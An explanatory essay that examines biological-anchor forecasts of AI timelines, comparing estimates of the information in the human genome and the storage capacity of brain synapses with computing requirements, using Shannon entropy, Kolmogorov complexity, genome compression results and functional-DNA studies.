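# Comparing the information in the human genome and brain with computing capacity to forecast AI

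## The comparison and the units it uses

One way to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) is to start with a quantity that scientists have measured or estimated in living things, such as the number of letters in human DNA or the number of operations a brain performs each second. The forecaster assumes that an AI with human abilities will need about as much, and works out when computers will supply it. The method is appealing because the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible at some finite size, and because computing power has grown along a fairly smooth curve that forecasters can extend.

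Roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Yudkowsky (2021) describes the forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* to argue against it. Moravec started with the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations scientists understood in most detail, and scaled up to estimate that the whole brain performs 10¹³ (ten trillion) operations per second. He projected from the trend in computer speeds that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, so he expected strong AI around then.

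Without its particular numbers, the argument has five premises:

1. The biological quantity is X.
2. X is the quantity that produces intelligence.
3. An AI of similar ability needs about as much.
4. That amount converts into a number of parameters, a length of code or an amount of training compute.
5. The amount becomes affordable at date T.

The conclusion is that AI will arrive at about T. In Moravec's case X was a number of operations per second, so the conversion in premise 4 took almost no work. The conversion is harder in later versions, which deal with systems that learn. The modern question, as Karnofsky puts it in *Forecasting transformative AI*, is what it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when that will be cheap enough for someone to try.

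A forecaster who has a required amount of computing and a growth rate can calculate the date. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls this step "simple division", though it also takes a logarithm. If a project can afford an amount C today, needs an amount R, and the affordable amount doubles every d years, the wait is d × log₂(R/C) years. Forecasters accept very rough biological estimates because errors in R have a limited effect on the date. A tenfold error moves it by 3.3 doublings, which is less than seven years if the doubling time is two years.

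The formula doesn't help with premise 3, the claim that an AI needs about as much as the organism has. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020), who studied the question for the funder Open Philanthropy, compares the problem to bridging a river with bricks when you know of only one bridge, an old one. Counting its bricks can show that 100,000 are enough, but not how few would do. If the old bridge is steel, asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to it hardly makes sense until you say what you want to know. Similarly, a measurement of the brain is evidence of how much would be enough for an AI, and only if someone also has the right software.

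Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that the timing of AI depends on the supply of computing power, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power an AI requires at each level of knowledge. There is a good graph of the first but nothing comparable for the other two. If that is right, premise 3 has no single correct number, because the requirement falls as designers learn more. Premise 5 also doesn't establish the conclusion, since a developer could be able to pay for the computing and still not have the AI. Karnofsky accepts this, noting that a developer also needs researchers, experiments and some way to give the system a huge number of attempts at the task.

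### Units

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Eight bits make a byte. DNA has two strands, each a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists label A, C, G and T. A always pairs with T, and C with G, so one strand determines the other. Geneticists therefore count in base pairs, treating each pair as one letter. Picking one of four letters takes two yes-or-no choices, so a base pair carries at most two bits, and four base pairs fit in a byte.

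A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals, and it connects to other neurons at junctions called synapses. When a neuron fires, a brief electrical pulse, or spike, travels down its output fibre. At each synapse, the pulse can release a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often sum up the size of that effect in one number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the past activity of the two cells, which is one way a brain learns.

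Engineers based artificial neural networks loosely on this scheme. In these networks, simple units pass numbers to each other through weighted links. The adjustable numbers in a network are called parameters, and most of them are the weights of links. Training sets their values. In Karnofsky's example, a speech-recognition model receives a recording, guesses the words and then receives the correct answer. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to improve similar guesses, and it does this millions of times. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) describes the weights of a trained network as a summary of its knowledge of the task, which is the usual reason for comparing parameters with synapses.

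A FLOP, short for floating point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. FLOP and FLOP/s differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour, but they are easy to confuse in print because some authors write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the rate.

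Training compute also differs from the compute needed to run a finished model. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more.

### Capacity, Shannon information and Kolmogorov complexity

Two bits per base pair is a measure of capacity, or how much a stretch of DNA could hold if someone were free to choose every letter. Capacity is easy to calculate, and Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* treats the amount that a person's DNA could store as a question with a precise answer. But most people use "information" to mean something closer to content, which can differ even when capacity is the same, as it does between a blank notebook and a full one.

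Suppose there are four strings, each a million DNA letters long. The first is the letter A repeated a million times. The second repeats ACGT throughout. The third is the digits of π in base four, with A, C, G and T standing for 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the fourth, each letter is chosen at random. All four have a capacity of two million bits, or 250,000 bytes.

Claude Shannon published the standard measure of information in 1948. It applies to a source that emits messages with known probabilities, and its value, the entropy, is the average number of bits that a message from the source conveys:

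H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

The sum runs over the possible messages, and p is the probability of each. Four equally likely letters have an entropy of two bits per letter. If A turns up half the time, C a quarter, and G and T an eighth each, the entropy drops to 1.75 bits. A sender can achieve that average by giving common letters shorter codewords, such as 0 for A, 10 for C, 110 for G and 111 for T. Shannon proved that any code that lets a receiver recover every message must average at least as many bits as the entropy, and that the best such code comes within one bit of it. A source that always emits A has an entropy of zero because the next letter provides no new information.

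The answer depends on the probabilities, which someone has to supply. *Organized Complexity* (2016) gives the formula for a string on the assumption that each character's probability is the same at every position, so the order of the letters makes no difference. The repeated ACGT comes out at the full two million bits, as though it were random, because each letter fills a quarter of the places. A better model of the source would capture that pattern, but an ordinary statistical model would still fail to capture the one in π.

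It may not be clear what source a single object comes from. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, observe that a source with just two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however long and complex the messages are. They raise the same problem for the hereditary information in DNA. If an animal is one draw from all the life forms on Earth, picking it out would take only 100 bits even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

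Kolmogorov complexity does not require probabilities. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. For the string of As, the program is an instruction to print A a million times. Writing the number one million takes about 20 bits, and the rest of the program stays nearly the same size however long the string gets. A short program can also print the digits of π. For random letters, almost certainly no program is shorter than one that quotes the whole string.

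| A million letters | Capacity | Shannon information, from letter frequencies alone | Kolmogorov complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repeated | 2 million bits | 0 | a very short program |
| ACGT repeated | 2 million bits | 2 million bits | a very short program |
| π in base four | 2 million bits | about 2 million bits | a short program |
| Random letters | 2 million bits | about 2 million bits | about 2 million bits |

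The choice of programming language matters little. A translator from one language to another has a fixed length, so switching languages changes the complexity of any object by no more than a fixed amount. A more serious limitation is that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary string. People can instead compress the string and use the combined size of the compressed file and the program that unpacks it as an upper limit. Any figure from compressing a genome is an upper limit of this kind, and it can fall if someone finds a regularity that earlier methods missed.

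Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure usefulness. It is highest for random strings, and nearly all strings are close to random. Fewer than one in a thousand has a description ten bits shorter than itself. A stretch of DNA whose letters had drifted at random would count in full even if it did nothing for the organism. So redundancy, the part of a record that one could remove or predict from the rest without losing what matters, has to include harmless noise as well as repetition. A compression program can find repetition, but identifying the noise requires knowing what the DNA does.

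### Design, memory and work

A biological number may describe the length of a design, the amount a system stores after it has grown and learned, or the work it does each second. The genome is a design, and its nearest counterpart in AI is arguably the code that defines and trains a network, though people dispute that match. An adult brain stores information in its synapses, which correspond to a network's trained parameters. The brain's work consists of spikes crossing synapses, which forecasters convert into FLOP/s.

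| Quantity | What it describes | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | length of the design (capacity) | 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes |
| Neurons in a human brain | number of parts | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Synapses in a human brain | number of parts | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Human brain, storage | amount stored after learning | 10¹⁵ bits |
| Human brain, activity | work per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
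| GPT-3, a language model of 2020 | total work in training | 10²³ FLOP |

A short design can produce a large store of information, just as a short program can print a million letters. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that listing all the connections in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 100,000 to a million times as much information as the genome holds. As an example of a short design, they give the wiring rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which specifies a grid of any size.

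Storage and computation are also separate requirements, although a designer can sometimes trade one for the other. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to hold all the synaptic weights, so he had the computer regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. This took less memory but more computation. Carlsmith's own range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s covers only operations and assumes enough memory and fast enough communication.

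Confusing these quantities causes far larger errors than measuring any of them badly. Someone who reasons that programmers must write 10¹⁵ bits of code because a brain stores 10¹⁵ bits is calling for about 170,000 times the length of the genome. The reverse mistake is to conclude that an educated adult mind would fit into 750 megabytes because the genome does, even though the genome contains nothing that a person learns at school.

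Confusing a rate with a total is an even worse mistake. If someone compares GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP with a brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and ignores the "per second", the model looks a hundred million times bigger than the brain. But a brain working at that rate would perform 10²³ operations in 10⁸ seconds, or about three years.

The forecast date depends on a logarithm, so small errors barely change it, but errors of this size change it by decades. With a two-year doubling time, a factor of 170,000 moves the date by about 35 years, and a factor of a hundred million by about 53. Forecasters who use the right units must still choose a biological quantity in premise 2, and that choice matters just as much. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to train an AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution, starting from several biological quantities in turn. According to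 a summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra's middle estimate was about 10²⁸ FLOP when based on the computation in one human brain between birth and age 32, and about 10⁴¹ FLOP when based on all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons evolved.

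## How much information the human genome holds

The usual starting figure of 750 megabytes comes from rounding the human genome to three billion base pairs and allowing two bits for each. In *The complete sequence of a human genome*, Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022) published the first version with no gaps, covering every chromosome except the Y. It has 3,054,815,472 base pairs, or 764 megabytes. A later release adds a Y chromosome, for a total of about 3.117 billion base pairs, or 779 megabytes. Mitochondrial DNA would add only about four kilobytes. Forecasters round these numbers differently, with Cotra using 750 million bytes and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil using 800 million.

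The last part of the genome to be finished shows that capacity can have little to do with content. About 182 million letters of the complete sequence, or 45 megabytes of capacity, have no counterpart in the version that geneticists used before. According to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*, 92% of those letters belong to repeats. Nurk and colleagues predict that the added letters contain only 99 of the genome's 19,969 protein-coding genes, or half a per cent.

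### The second copy

Most human cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, so the DNA in a cell has a capacity of nearly 1.6 gigabytes. Forecasters count one copy because the other is almost the same. Szewczyk and Rahmann (2026), in *Hecate*, cite an estimate that a typical person's genome differs from the reference sequence at about 20 million base pairs, or 0.6% of the total. They also give a formula for the cost of storing one sequence when the reader already has a similar one. If a fraction p of the letters have changed at random, each letter costs about

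h(p) + p × log₂3 bits, where h(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)).

The first term is the number of bits per letter needed to record which letters differ, and the second is the number needed to record which of the three other letters replaces each one. With p at 0.006, the total is 0.062 bits per letter, so a second copy would need about 24 megabytes.

Real differences take less space because they tend to cluster, and a compressor needs fewer bits to describe a cluster than the same number of scattered changes. When Szewczyk and Rahmann compressed two people's genomes against the reference, the result was 35.6 megabytes, or about 18 each. *Genome Compression Against a Reference* (Laud, Menghani and Keralapura, 2020) describes an earlier tool that lists only the differences and needs about four megabytes. By any of these figures, the second copy adds 3% or less.

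### What compression can remove

A lossless compressor turns a file into a shorter one from which it can rebuild every letter. The best ones read the DNA in order and use the letters already read to estimate the probability of each possible next letter. As in Shannon's scheme, they then encode the more probable letters in fewer bits.

Nurk and colleagues class 53.9% of the complete human genome as repeats, which suggests that DNA should compress very well. Most of these repeats are transposable elements, stretches of DNA that have copied themselves from place to place in the genome over millions of years. The best known is Alu, which is about 300 letters long. It belongs to a class of short elements that fills 390 million letters, enough for more than a million copies of that length. A class of longer elements fills another 632 million. Satellite DNA, in which one unit repeats end to end,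 often thousands of times, fills 150 million.

General-purpose compressors do badly on the genome. In *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge*, Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026) tested a range of them on the first 250 million characters of the complete genome file. The common program gzip needed 2.404 bits per character, which is worse than writing each letter in two bits. It looks for exact repeats within a short stretch of recent text, and DNA has few of those. The best program, which mixes the predictions of several models, needed 1.847 bits per character.

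Programs designed for DNA compress it better because they account for its patterns, such as repeats whose copies have some letters changed or run in the opposite direction on the other strand. *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks* (Silva, Pratas and Pinho, 2020) describes GeCo3, which has separate models for such patterns and a small neural network that learns how much weight to give each model. GeCo3 compresses a human genome to 561 megabytes. Szewczyk and Rahmann's program reaches 1.56 bits per character on the complete genome, including the file's line breaks and letter case.

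*DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* (2026) reports a lower figure, 1.47 bits per letter, using a network of the kind that predicts text. This result is fourth in a public ranking for the complete genome, slightly behind the top three. But the network was trained beforehand on the DNA of many species, and decompressing the file requires a copy of it. A network of that type has on the order of 100 million parameters, or about 200 megabytes at two bytes each. Including it would offset nearly all of the 206 megabytes it saves, so the result isn't a better upper limit on the genome's Kolmogorov complexity. GeCo3 avoids this problem by learning from the file as it compresses it.

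Lossless compression reduces the genome from 779 megabytes to around 570 to 610, a saving of roughly a quarter. The saving is small because most repeats are old. Each copy has collected its own mutations since it appeared, and a lossless program has to record every one. According to the formula for the second copy, a repeat that differs from its template at one letter in ten still needs 0.63 bits per letter, and one that differs at three in ten needs 1.36. Much of the compressed file therefore records mutations that probably never affected anyone.

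Kurzweil's figures are far lower. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he writes that the genome has "only 23 million bytes of useful information" once you remove redundancies such as Alu. He has since used a figure of 50 million bytes. For his 800-million-byte genome, these figures equal 0.06 and 0.125 bits per letter, and no compressor comes close to either. Even deleting every repeat, which would not be lossless, leaves 1.4 billion letters, or about 350 million bytes. He has to discard six-sevenths of this non-repeating DNA to reach 50 million bytes, and more than nine-tenths to reach 23 million.

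His numbers make more sense as estimates of how much DNA does something useful. At two bits per letter, 50 million bytes hold 200 million letters, or about 6% of the genome, and 23 million bytes hold about 3%. Both are within the range that biologists have proposed for the functional genome, although his method could not have produced a valid estimate of its size.

### How much of the genome is functional

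In 2012 ENCODE, a large project to catalogue biochemical activity in human DNA, reported that about 80% of the genome was functional. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, explain that this figure counts any stretch of DNA that gave a positive result in at least one of the project's biochemical tests, such as those that detect whether a cell copies the stretch into RNA or whether a protein attaches to it. They object that the total depends on which experiments the project ran and where it set the statistical cut-offs. It also includes introns, parts of a gene that the cell copies into RNA and then cuts out, only because the cell copies them.

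Dan Graur and colleagues made a more basic objection in 2013. They argued that a piece of DNA may have many effects, but its function is the effect for which natural selection preserves it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

DNA can be active and still useless. For example, a protein might attach wherever a particular sequence of six letters occurs. There are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible sequences of that length, so in random DNA any particular one appears about once every 4,096 letters. A genome of 3.1 billion letters would have about 760,000 such sites on one strand by chance. A laboratory could detect the protein at many of them, even though changing the letters there might make no difference to the person.

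Comparing species helps show which letters of the genome matter. Mutations occur all over the genome, but those that change an important letter tend to disappear because the people or animals carrying them leave fewer descendants, while other mutations accumulate. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) describes the result as a survivorship bias. After tens of millions of years, the letters that still match across many species are mostly "constrained", meaning that selection has removed changes to them.

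Rands and colleagues aligned the genomes of two species and measured the distances between neighbouring insertions and deletions, which are mutations that add or remove letters. If these mutations survived equally well everywhere, long stretches without them would be rare. The real genomes have more of these stretches than expected, and the size of the excess gives an estimate of how much DNA is under constraint in both species.

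Estimates of how much human DNA selection preserves depend on which species is compared with humans. Humans share about 111 million letters of constrained DNA with horses, 89 million with rabbits and 69 million with mice, and the amount falls steadily as the two genomes become more different. Rands and colleagues attribute this to turnover, in which some DNA loses its function in each lineage while other DNA gains one. They estimate that half of today's constrained DNA outside protein-coding sequence has turned over in roughly the last 130 million years, while the same turnover in protein-coding sequence would take over a billion years. By extending the trend back to a species compared with itself, they estimate that selection now preserves 8.2% of the human genome, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%. That range corresponds to 220 to 286 million letters, or 55 to 72 megabytes.

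The extrapolation assumes that the total amount of functional DNA stays constant over time, which Rands and colleagues call reasonable but unproven. Later evidence supports the idea that recently gained DNA can matter. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* examined stretches of DNA that control genes and are conserved specifically in primates. In data from 141,456 people, the genes these stretches probably control had fewer disabling mutations than expected by chance.

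Other methods give similar figures. In 2010, *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome to be under Selective Constraint Using GERP++* compared humans with 33 other mammals and found 215 million letters in constrained stretches, about 7% of the genome. A later project, Zoonomia, aligned the genomes of 240 species of placental mammal. One of its papers, *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (2023), estimates that about 13% of the genome is under some degree of constraint, but lists only 3.53%, or 101 million letters, as constrained at a strict statistical threshold. These two figures are compatible because it can be clear that a large group of letters has changed less than expected without constraint, even when it is unclear which individual letters are constrained.

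A reasonable range for the functional share of the genome is thus 7% to 13%; the 80% figure measures something else. Conservation misses some functional DNA, such as sequences that became useful very recently, which makes the estimate too low. But converting the functional letters to bytes at two bits each overestimates the information, since many of them could be different without harm. The method that looks at insertions and deletions finds stretches whose length and arrangement matter, and some letters within them may still be free to vary.

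The size of this effect is easiest to see in protein-coding DNA, which a cell reads three letters at a time. Telling the 64 possible triplets apart would take six bits, but they stand for only 20 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and a stop signal. Picking one of these 21 meanings takes at most 4.4 bits. Figures from Rands and colleagues imply about 33 million letters of constrained protein-coding sequence. This comes to 8 megabytes at two bits per letter, or 6 megabytes if only the meanings count. Compression would not shrink it much further. "Protein is incompressible", a 1999 paper by Craig Nevill-Manning and Ian Witten that Szewczyk and Rahmann cite, found that looking at more of the preceding sequence did little to help predict the next amino acid.

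The table lists these steps in order of size. The sizes are based on two bits per letter, except for the compressed genome and the last row.

| What to count | Size | What someone has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies in a cell | 1,560 MB | Every letter of both copies counts separately |
| One copy | 779 MB | The second copy adds too little to matter |
| DNA active in ENCODE's tests (80%) | 620 MB | Any biochemical activity is a function |
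| One copy after lossless compression | 570–610 MB | Noise counts, but repetition that programs can find doesn't |
| One copy without its repeats | 350 MB | No repeat does anything useful |
| DNA under some constraint across mammals (13%) | 93 MB | Function shows up as conservation between species |
| DNA under selection in humans now (8.2%) | 55–72 MB | The total amount of functional DNA stays constant over time |
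| Letters that pass a strict test of conservation (3.5%) | 25 MB | Letters with weaker evidence don't count |
| Constrained protein-coding sequence | 8 MB | DNA that controls genes holds no design information |
| The same, counting only amino acids | 6 MB | The choice between triplets with the same meaning never matters |

The single-copy figure is about 130 times the figure in the last row. If the computing an AI needs were proportional to genome size, using one figure instead of the other would shift a forecast by seven doublings, or 14 years at two years per doubling.

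Good evidence supports cutting the estimate from 779 megabytes to about 70, because most of the genome can change without killing the animal. Cutting it below 10 by counting only the protein-coding sequence is much harder to defend. That would leave out almost nine-tenths of the DNA that selection preserves, including the sequences that determine when and where each gene is active. Those sequences are a large part of the instructions for building a brain. Every cell in a body has nearly the same genes, and a neuron differs from a liver cell largely because of which ones are active.

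### The share that concerns the brain

Another way to get a number below 10 megabytes is to start with all the functional DNA and count only the part that concerns the brain. Forecasters have argued over one such figure, 7.5 megabytes, which is 1% of the genome. This part is hard to count because the genome is not divided into sections for different organs. The gene PAX6, for example, helps form the eyes and the pancreas as well as parts of the brain. Neurons also need the genes that every cell uses to make energy, copy its DNA and build its outer membrane.

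The result depends heavily on the rule for sharing out such genes. The Human Protein Atlas, a catalogue of gene activity in different tissues, lists roughly four-fifths of all protein-coding genes as active in the brain, but only about one in eight as more active there than in the rest of the body. If these fractions applied to 64 megabytes of functional DNA, counting every gene active in the brain would give 51 megabytes, and counting only those more active there would give 8. Neither fraction was meant for this use, and DNA that controls genes may divide up differently from the genes themselves. Still, the sixfold difference comes entirely from the counting rule, so better measurements of gene activity won't remove it.

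Kolmogorov complexity helps to explain why the genome's information can't be divided cleanly between the brain and the rest of the body. "The information for the brain" could mean the length of the shortest program that would produce a brain starting from nothing. That program would have to include most of what a body needs, since a brain is made of living cells. The phrase could also mean how much longer the shortest program for a body becomes when the body has to include a brain. This second number could be much smaller, because the brain's instructions can use parts that the rest of the body needs anyway. Both definitions are fair, so a forecaster should say which one they mean.

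### Genome size in other species

The raw size of a genome does not measure the complexity of the design, since some plants and fish have much larger genomes than people. The loblolly pine genome that Szewczyk and Rahmann used as a test file has 22.5 billion base pairs, about seven times as many as the human genome. The South American lungfish has about 91 billion. The largest genome anyone has measured belongs to *Tmesipteris oblanceolata*, a small fern from New Caledonia. It has about 160 billion base pairs, which gives it a capacity of 40 gigabytes, some 50 times the human figure.

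Biologists have known about this mismatch for decades and call it the C-value paradox, after an old term for the amount of DNA in a cell. It arises mainly because transposable elements multiply in some lineages faster than those lineages lose them. Compressing the genomes removes some repetition but doesn't put the species in a more sensible order. Silva and colleagues compressed the Norway spruce and human genomes with the same program, and the spruce genome still took up 1,710 megabytes, compared with 561 for the human one. Old copies of transposable elements have mutated so much that a compressor has to store them largely as new material.

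The same experiment compressed the chimpanzee genome to 552 megabytes and the gorilla genome to 539, so the human figure is larger by 2% and 4%, respectively. Differences that small could easily come from how completely each genome had been sequenced. Whatever makes human minds different from those of other apes has almost no effect on the compressed size.

This test is harder to run on functional DNA because the estimates come from comparing mammals with each other. The method that gave 8.2% assumes that the total amount of functional DNA stays constant, so a mouse would have about as much as a person. If that is roughly true, even the best measure of functional DNA does little to predict an animal's intelligence. An argument from genome size can still use it, but only to set a limit on how long the instructions for a human are.

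### How fast selection can add information

Another approach is to estimate how much design information evolution has had time to add to the genome. *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (Adami, 2011) describes adaptation as a process that fixes information about the environment in a population's genomes, some of which can be lost when the environment changes. If selection can add only a limited number of bits per generation, the number of generations limits the total.

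In a simple model of this limit, each couple has eight children and two survive to have children of their own, which keeps the population steady. Selection then picks a quarter of each generation. Picking one option in four takes log₂4 = 2 bits, so selection can add at most two bits per generation, and only if every death is due to the child's genes rather than bad luck. Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated about six million years ago, or 240,000 generations at 25 years each. Selection could therefore have added at most 480,000 bits, or 60 kilobytes, to the human line since then.

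Robert Worden argued in "A speed limit for evolution" (1995) that selection on any one part of an animal is only a fraction of the total selection, so the information specifying that part grows by a fraction of a bit per generation. He concluded that the design of the human brain differs from that of the chimpanzee brain by at most about five kilobytes.

This limit is much weaker in species that reproduce sexually, so the step from ape to human intelligence could take up more space than the roughly two pages of text that the limit implies. David MacKay showed this in a 2003 textbook, *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. In his model, G sites in the genome each have a good and a bad version, and fitness is the number of good ones. Children receive a random mixture of their parents' versions, so the number of good ones varies from child to child by roughly √G. Keeping the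 fittest children raises the average by a similar amount, and the next round of mixing creates new variation. The 8.2% estimate corresponds to about 500 million bits of functional DNA. If G is that large, √G is about 22,000, so selection could improve thousands of sites per generation instead of two.

MacKay's model makes it easy for evolution to gather information, because it assumes that every site has the same effect, that the effects add up, and that selection acts on the exact total. "Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution" (2022), by Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik, proves a more general limit. Under any pattern of selection, mutation and recombination, information cannot build up faster than the population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness is lost or varies. In a population of 10,000, that limit could be thousands of times higher than the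 simple one. Worden's figure of five kilobytes therefore depends on assumptions that later work doesn't use, and it would be unwise to base a forecast on it.

The limits are also loose over longer periods. At two bits per generation and one generation a year, evolution could have added up to 150 megabytes in the about 600 million years that animals have existed. This is more than twice the 8.2% estimate, so a functional genome of that size has had time to evolve even at the slow rate.

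The need to keep information once selection has added it sets a tighter limit. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations. The more of the genome that is functional, the more of those mutations do harm, and the more children each couple must have for two healthy ones to survive. Graur used this reasoning in 2017 to argue that no more than 25% of the human genome can be functional, and that the true share is probably much lower. A quarter of the genome is 195 megabytes, which is far below the 620 megabytes that ENCODE's tests would imply but consistent with every estimate based on conservation.

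## How much information the brain holds

An adult brain holds what a person has learned as well as what the genome helped to build, and no instrument can measure the total directly. Estimates range from about 10⁹ bits, which would fit on a compact disc, to more than 10¹⁵, which would fill over a hundred one-terabyte drives. They vary this much mainly because they measure different things. The highest estimates come from listing all the brain's connections. Counting the strengths each synapse can take gives somewhat lower figures, and testing what people remember gives far lower ones.

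### Listing the connections

One way to write down a brain's wiring is to number the neurons, go through them in order and list the targets of each. *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness* repeats the usual counts of 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or roughly 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. Naming each target takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰), or 36.3 bits, so the list would be 3.6 × 10¹⁵ to 3.6 × 10¹⁶ bits long.

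A better code shortens the list, because the order of a neuron's targets doesn't matter. If a neuron has k targets among N neurons, the cost of each target falls to about

log₂(N × e / k) bits, where e ≈ 2.718.

The estimate is 27.6 bits per synapse at the low synapse count and 24.3 at the high one. This makes the total 2.8 × 10¹⁵ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶ bits, or 350 terabytes to 3 petabytes.

Shuvaev and colleagues give a figure of at least 10¹⁵ bits for the cortex, assuming about 10¹⁰ neurons. That is enough to list 3,000 connections for each neuron, using 33 bits to identify each target neuron. A full table with a yes or no for every pair of neurons would have 10²⁰ entries, nearly all "no". Full tables are practical only for small nervous systems. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so its table has 302² entries and takes up about 11 kilobytes.

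In all these figures, any neuron can connect to any other. Real neurons connect mostly to nearby cells, so specifying their targets takes less information. If each neuron's 1,200 targets were among the nearest 100,000 cells, each target would take about eight bits to specify, and the total would drop below 10¹⁵ bits.

Adding anatomical detail makes the list of synapses even longer. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) compares a record that identifies only the two neurons and terminals at each synapse with records that add their positions and sizes. The length of the list doesn't measure how much the brain has learned, because a brain with completely random wiring would need a list at least as long.

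### The strengths of synapses

The list of connections leaves out how strong each one is. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated how many different strengths a synapse can have. They studied synapses on spines, tiny knobs on the branches where a neuron receives signals. They used the size of the spine head as a stand-in for the synapse's strength, because larger heads go with stronger synapses.

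The tissue came from the hippocampus of three adult rats. The hippocampus is a part of the brain that helps form new memories. The main sample was a block about as wide as a red blood cell. It contained 449 synapses, and 287 spines lay completely inside it.

The estimate depends on a natural experiment. Occasionally one neuron's output fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have then had the same history of signals, so if history sets their size precisely, they should match. In 17 such pairs they matched closely, with a typical standard deviation of 8.3% of the mean. Across all the spines, the largest head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many sizes fit into that range if an observer can tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time:

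number of sizes = log(60) / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

The 1.015 is the number of standard deviations corresponding to the 69% threshold. Picking one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits. Raising the threshold to 76% hardly changes the result, giving 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, revised the method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*. They sorted 288 spine heads from the same block by size into bins no wider than the typical mismatch within a pair, which they estimated at 12% from ten pairs. The spines filled 24 bins. A synapse would hold 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, but Shannon's formula gives 4.1 bits for the actual frequencies. The earlier method assumed that spine sizes filled the whole range without gaps, so one extreme value could distort the result. Adding a single large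 spine from an older study raised the earlier method's count of sizes from 26 to 39, but raised the new method's count only from 24 to 25.

Ten pairs of synapses from a small piece of rat hippocampus are weak evidence about the human brain, and the number of bits per synapse varies even within the hippocampus. According to *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, stimulation that strengthens synapses in another part of the hippocampus also increases how much they can store. Still, an error in the number of synapse sizes has little effect, because the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sizes, so half as many sizes would mean only one bit less. At 4.1 to 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses could hold 4 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 50 to 590 terabytes.

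### Capacity and stored information

Both teams call their result a lower bound. It is a lower bound on capacity, because a synapse might also store information in properties other than its size, and better measurements might show that its size is even more precise. The number of distinguishable sizes works better as an upper limit on how much the brain has actually stored.

Adding up the capacities of synapses can overstate how much information they hold, as the matched pairs show. Each synapse in a pair has a capacity of 4.7 bits, which adds up to 9.4 bits. But the size of one predicts the size of the other, so together they hold little more than 4.7 bits. The measurement was possible only because of this redundancy.

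Noise can also inflate the figure. If spines drifted at random across all 24 sizes, the estimate would still be 4.59 bits, even though they stored no information. The matched pairs rule out pure drift because they show that a synapse's history affects its size, but they don't show that the animal can use every detail of that history. Some drift does occur. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* analyses random changes in the number of receptors at a synapse, which can erase stored information unless the cell uses energy to counteract them.

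The brain also has to retrieve the information it stores. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could recover everything the synapses' possible states could encode. A neuron responds to the combined effect of many unreliable synapses. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse would need to average its activity over a period of six seconds to 22 minutes to reach the precision they observed, so a single spike can't reveal its exact strength.

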